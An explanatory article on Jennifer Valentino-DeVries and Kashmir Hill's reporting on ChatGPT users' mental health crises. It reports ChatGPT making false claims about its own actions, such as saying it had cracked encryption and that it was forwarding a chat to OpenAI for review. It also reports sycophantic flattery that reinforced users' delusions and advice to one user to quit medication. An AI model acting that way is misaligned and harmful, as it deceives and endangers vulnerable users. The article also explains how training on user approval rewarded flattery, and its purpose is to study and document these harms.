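# Jennifer Valentino-DeVries's reporting on ChatGPT and users' mental health crises

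## Who Jennifer Valentino-DeVries is and how the ChatGPT story began

Jennifer Valentino-DeVries is an investigative reporter at The New York Times who has covered technology since 2010. She and fellow Times technology reporter Kashmir Hill wrote two articles about people who had mental health crises while using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The first, from November 2025, traces the decisions that led OpenAI to release versions of ChatGPT that flattered users. The second, from January 2026, describes the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists.

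Before Valentino-DeVries began covering mental health crises among ChatGPT users, her colleagues at the Times had already written two stories describing such crises from the users' perspective. The stories, published in the summer of 2025, were about a New York accountant and a Toronto recruiter.

### Career

Valentino-DeVries worked at The Wall Street Journal for more than a decade as an interactive producer, a reporter and a member of the investigative team, and left at the end of 2016, according to USENIX's biographical page, *Jennifer Valentino-DeVries*. She was a key reporter on "What They Know", the Journal's long series about the personal data companies collect. Soltani, in *Wall Street Journal's "What They Know" Series*, recalls that it grew out of a single article, for which he measured how widely websites tracked their visitors. He was later the main technical consultant for many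 of the stories that followed. The series was a finalist for the 2012 Pulitzer Prize for explanatory reporting, and the Pulitzer Prizes' 2012 finalist list credits the Journal's staff as a whole.

At the Journal, she also covered phone tracking and online pricing, both of which involved technology that worked out of sight. In September 2011, she reported on "stingrays", devices the FBI uses to track mobile phones, and on whether agents need a search warrant to use them, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2011). In 2012, the Journal revealed that the office-supply chain Staples charged online shoppers different prices depending on their location, according to The Conversation. The companies in that investigation, including Home Depot, responded that physical stores also vary their prices by location, according to IRE's *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers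 on user data*.

After the Journal, she helped launch the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and reported on Facebook for ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. The Times then hired her for its investigations desk. In a staff announcement reprinted by Talking Biz News, her editor there, Gabriel Dance, wrote that she would cover technology, social media platforms and artificial intelligence. She was at the paper by May 2019.

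Valentino-DeVries was on the Times team whose project on fatal traffic stops won the paper's staff the 2022 Pulitzer Prize for national reporting, her best-known prize. According to the prize citation, the project "quantified a disturbing pattern". Profiles of her tend to conflate it with an earlier investigation into deaths in police custody. The two are related, and in her remarks on the day of the prize, which Friends of The Daily Texan published, she traced the winning work back to the custody reporting of 2020.

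### How she works

The custody investigation best illustrates her method. After Minneapolis police officers killed George Floyd in 2020, a Times editor wanted to know how many other people had died during arrest or in custody after saying "I can't breathe". A quick search found about eight. The team hoped to find five more and ended with over 70, according to UT Austin's *Jennifer Valentino-DeVries Part of Pulitzer Prize-Winning Team*. She told the university that when something happens over and over, it is important to document it as "a systemic problem, and not just a single event".

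By comparing the cases, the reporters noticed two patterns that would have been hard to see in a single case. The authorities repeatedly blamed deaths on sickle cell trait, a genetic condition that is usually harmless, and the same medical experts repeatedly defended police departments. The Times eventually found 47 cases over 25 years in which officials or the defenders of accused officers had cited the trait. Scientific American's *Some Medical Examiners Say Sickle Cell Trait Causes Sudden Death—They're Wrong* referred to this count.

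Reporters can use a collection like this to prove that something recurs and to look for what the cases have in common. They cannot calculate a rate from it, because nobody has counted the people in the same situation who came to no harm. This limit matters more for chatbots than for policing, because a death in custody usually leaves an autopsy and often a court file, while outsiders can see a private ChatGPT log only if somebody hands it over.

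In *Taking Steps to Maximize Privacy While Covering the Lack of It*, a 2019 New York Times interview about her tools, Valentino-DeVries played down the idea that investigative reporters have secret techniques. She said she instead has the time to go through thousands of records, or to contact dozens of people before one agrees to talk. Almost every article she publishes brings in tips for the next. She also tests products herself, since technology executives tend to give canned answers. If she can see in a website's code that it sends users' locations to dozens of advertising firms, she can ask the company harder questions.

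That last technique reveals less about ChatGPT. A reporter can type messages into it and read the replies, but no browser tool will show how OpenAI trained the model or what its staff said before a release. A reporter needs someone inside the company to describe those things. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

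### ChatGPT, sycophancy and "AI psychosis"

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting the next word from patterns in the books, articles and web pages its makers trained it on. By August 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. GPT-4o was the default model until that month, and OpenAI updated it several times.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. It comes partly from training, in which companies ask people to rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. People like praise, so raters can reward flattery without meaning to. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites research in which well-written sycophantic answers beat correct ones in a noticeable share of comparisons. Sycophancy became a public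 embarrassment in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users found its flattery absurd.

One flattering answer does little damage, but a long exchange can become what the Times called a delusional spiral, in which the chatbot's replies strengthen a user's false belief step by step. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member now at Georgetown University, explained this to Hill and her colleague Dylan Freedman by comparing chatbots to improvising actors. The model predicts its next reply from both its training and the conversation so far. Once it has called an idea brilliant, that praise becomes part of the text it continues, and after a few hundred messages a blunt "this is wrong" no longer fits the conversation.

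A feature introduced in February 2025 may have made things worse by letting ChatGPT carry material from old conversations into new ones. Hill and Freedman observed that reports of delusional chats seemed to rise at about the time the feature arrived. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI was also changing the model in those months.

"AI psychosis" is the popular label for delusions or psychosis that appear or worsen with heavy chatbot use. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and a delusion is a false belief held against the evidence. The label is not a diagnosis, and it suggests a cause that doctors have not established. In *AI chatbots linked to psychosis, say doctors* (Schechner and Jargon, 2025), one psychiatrist says the technology may not introduce the delusion, but it accepts what the person tells it as true and reflects it back.

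Nobody knows how many cases there are. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) cited researchers' estimate that at least 17 delusional spirals had been reported, at least three of them involving ChatGPT. A month later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations, a broader category than delusional spirals.

### The first cases

Hill (2025) told the accountant's story in *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling*, published on 13 June 2025. Eugene Torres, 42, worked in Manhattan and had used ChatGPT since the previous year for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May he began discussing the theory that the world is a computer simulation with ChatGPT. It replied, "This world wasn't built for you. It was built to contain you."

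Torres spent the next week convinced that he was trapped in a false universe. When he asked how to get out and listed the drugs he was taking, ChatGPT told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine (a dissociative anaesthetic) and minimize contact with other people. He did as it said. It also told him that he could jump from a 19-storey building and fly if he believed it hard enough.

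In the story's opening sentence, Hill wrote that ChatGPT distorted Torres's sense of reality. The blogger John Gruber objected the same day that the story showed the chatbot had fed Torres's delusions, but not that it had caused them (Gruber, 2025). He pointed out that Torres had raised the simulation himself, and that a man on those three drugs did not sound completely stable to begin with.

Gruber has a point about the opening sentence. Hill's information about Torres's earlier health came from Torres and his mother, and it ruled out only a history of illness that might cause breaks with reality. But Gruber's "already unwell person" is a guess based on a list of drugs, and plenty of people wonder about the premise of *The Matrix* without losing touch with reality. It is impossible to tell from the published account what Torres would have believed that month without ChatGPT.

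The second case is better evidence because the user gave the Times his full ChatGPT history. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 8 August 2025) told the story of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May, he spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT, writing about 90,000 words and receiving more than a million in reply. The reporters read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to summarise the rest day by day, and wrote code to check their figures.

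Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began when he asked it to explain pi. He then remarked that current methods of modelling the world looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Toner, who reviewed the transcript, thought the tone changed at that point. ChatGPT went on to call Brooks's vague idea about time and numbers "revolutionary". At midnight on the first day, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered "not even remotely crazy".

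Over the following weeks, ChatGPT named the theory, proposed uses for it in cryptography and falsely claimed to have cracked standard encryption in a simulation. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the reporters consulted, said that language models often cheat when asked for code to verify something. ChatGPT then urged Brooks to warn the authorities, and he wrote to the US National Security Agency and called Canada's cybersecurity centre. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time.

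The record is a partial answer to Gruber, at least in this case. Brooks supplied curiosity and a loose idea, and most of what made the belief dangerous (the broken encryption, the duty to raise the alarm) came from the chatbot. Brooks also used cannabis regularly, and more as the stress grew. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought the cannabis was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and the therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan judged from the chat, while the therapist met Brooks only after the belief had collapsed, so both could be right about what they saw. Their disagreement is a good reason to be wary of the word "psychosis" in the popular label.

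Brooks stopped believing in his discoveries after he described them to Google's Gemini, which put the chance of their being true at close to zero. But Hill and Freedman then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from various points in his ChatGPT conversation and had each write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, confirming the breakthroughs. Gemini seems to have given Brooks a sceptical answer because he presented the whole fantastic claim at once in a first message. The test covers only one man's conversation and two models from mid-2025, but it suggests that the weakness was not limited to OpenAI's models.

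Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the transcript and drew attention to its ending. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT assured him that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review. It cannot do this, according to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs*. Brooks has since sued the company, Toronto Life reports.

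Such people came to the paper's notice haphazardly. Hill and Freedman contacted Brooks after he posted about his experience on Reddit. Others got Hill's name from the chatbot. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users* reported her account that ChatGPT had repeatedly advised users in distress or deep in conspiracy theories to email her, describing her as "empathetic" and "grounded". Cases found in these ways are not a representative sample of ChatGPT's users. Hill and Freedman also disclosed in their story that the Times was suing OpenAI over the use of copyrighted work.

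### Her articles on the subject

Valentino-DeVries has two known bylines on articles about ChatGPT and mental health, both shared with Hill. The bylines don't show who did which interviews.

- **23 November 2025:** *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, on the company's decisions and their effects on users.
- **26 January 2026:** an article by Valentino-DeVries and Hill on what more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists had seen in their patients, which a digest item, *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*, summarises.

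## How OpenAI came to release a version of ChatGPT that flattered users

The central finding of the November 2025 article is that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because users in a trial liked it and came back more often, even though the staff responsible for ChatGPT's manner thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI had admitted most of this in a blog post that May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries added what the post left out: which team objected and why, how much weight OpenAI gave to users returning daily, and how long people at the company had been worrying about this sort of problem.

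### The April update

OpenAI's researchers did not always care how often people used their products. In early 2023, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who had worked on products at Dropbox and Instacart, joined OpenAI in 2022 and became head of ChatGPT in 2025. He told the reporters that the tracking was controversial because, until then, a product succeeded if its demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

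For the April update, engineers built many slightly different candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving some users a new version and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

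HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which expert staff talk to a model and judge its manner. A member of Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

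Users began posting screenshots almost at once. When someone asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats, and also got an approving reply, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Georgetown Law lists a more serious example, in which ChatGPT told a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Some of these users were baiting the chatbot, so the screenshots are better evidence of how HH would respond than of harm to users.

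By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. HH had been available only in ChatGPT, not through the developer interface, as Neowin (2025) reported on the day of release. Outside researchers therefore had only a few days to examine it, and could do so only by chatting with it.

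### How a reward signal can favour flattery

OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the fullest account of what went wrong in training. To make an update, OpenAI takes a model that can already predict text, trains it on examples of good answers and then trains it further with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and OpenAI chooses how much each one counts.

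The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that will lose money. An accurate answer points out the losses, while a flattering one calls the plan bold and mentions the losses only in passing. Suppose also that each signal gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and that the answer's total is the weighted average of those scores.

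| | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| User approval | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total with approval at 20% of the weight | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Total with approval at 60% of the weight | 0.60 | 0.74 |

With these numbers, the flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than about 44% of the weight. Only the weights differ between the two cases. When training repeats this comparison over many prompts, the model learns to flatter. OpenAI has not published its real signals in this detail, and it called its explanation an "early assessment".

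The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because OpenAI had trained HH partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved of it. A flattering model should do well on such a test. None of OpenAI's formal pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

This gap is hard to excuse because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's stated approach. The danger was also known outside OpenAI. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had described "sycophant" models in 2021. In 2022, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic built a test for the behaviour, and Anthropic researchers warned that training on human feedback might encourage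 models to remain sycophantic.

OpenAI employees described the cause differently. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, while Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Both explanations can be true, since a system message can amplify a tendency that training has produced. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification of them.

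The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) traced the problem back further than the thumbs-up signal. Low (2025) reprinted the article as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that OpenAI had trained it heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way were barely better at science or reasoning, but people loved them on LM Arena, a public site where visitors pick the better of two models' answers. One person described the effect on daily users as a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

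If this is right, the April signal added to a habit OpenAI already had. The Journal's sources are anonymous, like many of the Times's, but its separate interviews support the same general account.

### Two accounts of the warning

OpenAI does not dispute the main point. It admits in its post that it chose good test results over the doubts of its expert testers, and that "this was the wrong call". The Times's claim about users returning daily goes a little further than the post. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among what an A/B test measures, but explains the decision only by saying that the users who tried the model had responded well.

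The accounts differ on whether anyone had identified the problem as sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, and the article places this before the release. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Some testers worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

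Both statements could be literally true. OpenAI wrote in its post that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and a Slack channel might count as discussion rather than as a formal test result. But the post suggests that testers felt only a vague unease, while the employees describe a team that had recognized the problem. If OpenAI's own specialists had identified the fault and managers released the model anyway, the problem lies in who can stop a launch rather than in the testing.

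Three employees' recollection of a specific channel seems more informative than a carefully worded company post, but the channel's messages would settle the question. Those messages may still become public. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### The version that came back

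Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the update from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies the replacement as a much older version, from 20 November 2024. The Times is almost certainly right, because OpenAI's release notes list updates to GPT-4o on 27 March and 25 April 2025, and then record on 29 April that the company had "reverted the most recent update". Undoing only the April update would have left the March version in place. The confusion may have come from the names that developers see, because OpenAI had not yet given the March version its own dated name.

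GG had problems too. While users were still complaining about HH, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Going by the dates in the release notes, those updates were GG and HH. The reporters say OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI presented the restored version more favourably, telling users in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that they were back on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". That may well be so, but a version could be more balanced than HH and still flatter people a lot. Altman's remark doesn't show how much GG flattered people either, and neither he nor the company gave a figure.

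Still, the timing of the cases suggests that OpenAI had not solved the problem in April. Eugene Torres, the New York accountant, and Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter, both had their delusional conversations in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. GG cannot fully explain the problem either. In March, Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. GG came out on 27 March, so unless all those emails arrived in the last days of the month, some of the conversations must have involved an older version.

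Altman asked several senior staff to look into the emails, but OpenAI had few ways to tell how common such conversations were. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet looking for signs of psychological distress.

### Earlier warnings

People at OpenAI had been arguing about emotionally vulnerable users since 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. Outside companies could already build products on OpenAI's language model, and one such product was Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, some wrote on forums that they needed the chatbot to manage depression or suicidal thoughts, Adler told the reporters.

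Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

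A second scare came in 2023, when Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. In long conversations, the chatbot made threats, and it told a Times columnist that it loved him. Employees again discussed how a badly behaved model might manipulate people.

Krueger's word "foreseen" is fair for dependence and for bad advice in a crisis, but less clearly so for delusions. Her tests had pointed to the risk of dangerous advice to people in crisis, and the Replika debate had raised the risk of dependence on a chatbot. Bing showed that long conversations could go wrong in ways short ones did not. But none of these was quite a prediction that ChatGPT would persuade a recruiter that he had broken the world's encryption. The staff warnings about user signals that the Journal reported come closer to the fault in HH, since they concerned the training method itself.

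### The study with MIT

OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being grew out of concern about its voice. In a May 2024 livestream, the company demonstrated a new voice mode that sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious that OpenAI cut the sound. Outside testers with early access told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. OpenAI safety researchers then worked with the MIT Media Lab to study the effects.

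The work had two parts. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in over 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported on a four-week trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

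People who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less with others. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report this correctly, but the trial doesn't establish that heavy use was the cause, because the researchers randomised voice and topic but let participants decide how long they talked. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of -0.09). Heavier use was also associated with a fall in socialising over the month (a correlation of -0.217), equivalent to roughly 5% of the variation between people.

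Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, which helps, but someone who has a bad month during the study may both avoid friends and talk to a chatbot more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the average changes over the four weeks could reflect holidays or the season.

The trial provides even less evidence about delusional spirals. Its questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising, dependence and compulsive use, but not delusions. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, while Brooks averaged about 14 hours. The data on ordinary ChatGPT use are more relevant to people like him. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy voice-mode users studied rarely or never showed most of the emotional cues the researchers looked for, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations.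 If harm is concentrated in such a small group, an average over all users could easily obscure it.

The Times simplified one result when it reported that voice mode "didn't make a difference". At equal amounts of use, people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. These advantages faded with longer use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

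One practical idea from the work was for ChatGPT to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. The safety researchers told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they were unsure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees said that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and that the idea lapsed for months, until after reports of severe effects on users had emerged.

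The sceptics were right that the study had not proved harm. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and remove, so it should not need as much proof as a medical treatment. The papers appeared in March 2025, the same month as the strange emails to Altman.

### "Code Orange"

By October 2025 OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less. Turley then declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had also used "code orange" that spring for its effort to deal with sycophancy.

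OpenAI was still under pressure in December, when Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Tangermann took this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if its models became more sycophantic. That intention does not appear in the quoted parts of the memo, and OpenAI told the Journal that it had changed its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence. ChatGPT still missed the company's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

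A goal of 5% more daily users is ordinary for a consumer business and does not show that OpenAI was ready to repeat its mistake. The company says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at how many users return, since coming back is a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. That is sometimes true, but users also returned more often to HH, so OpenAI needs another measure to tell whether people are coming back for help or for praise.

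## What the case counts and the survey of therapists can show

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died, according to the excerpt from the November 2025 article in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. By late January 2026, the Times had documented more than 50 cases.

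Like the Times's collection of deaths in police custody, these cases can't be used to calculate a rate. Fifty cases among 800 million weekly users would be one in 16 million, but the list is almost certainly incomplete. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots of all kinds, had documented almost 300 cases.

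The share of people who were hospitalized, nearly one in five, doesn't show how severe these episodes usually are. Relatives have a reason to contact a reporter or a lawyer after a death or a hospital stay, but someone who believes for two weeks that he has overturned physics and then recovers may tell nobody.

The cases don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises either, since some of the 50 might have fallen ill that year anyway. A newspaper can't find out how many, because that would require following similar people who used no chatbot, or one that flattered them less, and counting the crises in each group.

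### What the therapists and psychiatrists described

For the January 2026 article, more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the Times about their experiences. More than 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*. Some said chatbots had deepened their patients' isolation or anxiety. Many also saw benefits, such as patients understanding their diagnoses better. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026), which summarises several of the clinicians' cases, reports that patients also used chatbots to practise skills and as a sounding board that wouldn't judge them.

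A forensic psychiatrist at UC Davis Health had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in the previous year. For two of them, chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking before the crime, and both had developed messianic beliefs. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in one year whose delusions grew after long conversations with AI. Some had no history of mental illness.

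Becker's also mentions a healthcare professional who came to believe that her dead brother was communicating with her through a chatbot. She appears to be the woman whom Joseph Pierre and three colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco described in the medical journal paper *You're Not Crazy*. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she hoped to find a digital version of him. ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". It then told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

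She had no history of psychosis, but according to UCSF (2026) she had hardly slept for days, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. Her doctors had her medical history and chat logs, which is more than a reporter usually gets, but they still couldn't say how much of the episode was due to the chatbot.

"More than 30 out of 100" can't be read as 30% of all clinicians, because these therapists chose to talk to a newspaper about chatbots, and those who had dealt with an emergency had more reason to do so. In a larger American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, 15% reported patients with delusional thinking linked to AI use, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. That 15% is a share of psychologists rather than patients, so a psychologist with one such patient counts the same as a psychologist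 with ten.

### OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%

OpenAI, unlike reporters and clinicians, can look for signs of illness across all of ChatGPT's users. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that Altman had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. At that number, 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

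Becker's Behavioral Health mistakenly calls the weekly figure of 560,000 a monthly one. Different people may show signs in different weeks, so the monthly number could be well above 560,000.

The estimate counts possible signs in conversations, and OpenAI warns in a footnote that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. When a condition is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. As an invented example, suppose 100 out of a million users are having an emergency. A detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.06% of everybody else, which is about 600 people. It flags 690 users in total, or 0.07%, and 87% of them are false alarms. OpenAI has not said how accurate its detector is, but it does say that its estimates may "change materially" as its methods improve.

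The figure could also undercount the kind of case the Times described. OpenAI's system treats isolated delusions as less severe than psychosis or mania. A user like Allan Brooks, who wrote calmly for weeks about a mathematical discovery, might not have counted as an emergency.

Even an accurate figure would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. People with psychosis use ChatGPT too, and OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society. If the share of users showing signs of distress had risen after the GPT-4o updates of March and April 2025 and fallen when OpenAI withdrew the second one, that would be evidence that ChatGPT had an effect. But the October post covers only traffic from that autumn, when GPT-5 was already the default model.

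### Two attempts to measure how rare it is

In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a rough estimate of how common AI psychosis is. He asked his readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of it, without telling them the subject in advance. The 4,156 responses described 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent knew about 150 people well, which makes 623,400 people and a rate of about 1 in 8,000. He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year.

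Alexander could classify 60 of the cases. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness, and another 19 involved major risk factors such as drug use. In 16, the person had picked up odd ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal. The other six people had become fully psychotic with no known risk factor, and he based his strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year on them.

To check the method, Alexander also asked readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the true rates. But people can hide a delusion from their friends much more easily than a name. The strict estimate rests on six descriptions by people who may not have known about an earlier illness. Alexander offers his figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates, and as such they seem reasonable.

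The second attempt, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026), searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center's records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT". It found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

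Twenty-eight patients in over three years is few for a large hospital, but doctors' notes mention chatbots only if somebody brings them up, so the count may have missed cases. The Vanderbilt psychologist who spoke to the Times had seen seven cases in one year, equal to a quarter of the hospital's total, though some of those patients may be among the 28. Most of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this timing with the model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence for that connection, because more than half of the search period fell after the release and ChatGPT was gaining users throughout.

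About 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. This makes it harder to attribute the cases to long-standing illness alone. It does not show that the patients were healthy before, since everyone with a psychotic illness has a first episode at some point.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Most psychiatrists who have commented on the label "AI psychosis" dislike it, but many of them still take the problem seriously. In early 2026, the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members about the phenomenon and got 97 responses. About 62% called it "misleading, but concerning" and 8.5% called it overblown, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*.

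One objection to the label is that it assumes a cause. Karthik Sarma, one of the UCSF doctors who described the woman whose brother had died, prefers "AI-associated psychosis". One of his patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and heavy chatbot use could likewise be a symptom rather than a cause. It could also bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or become worse. Sarma says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but that nobody knows for sure.

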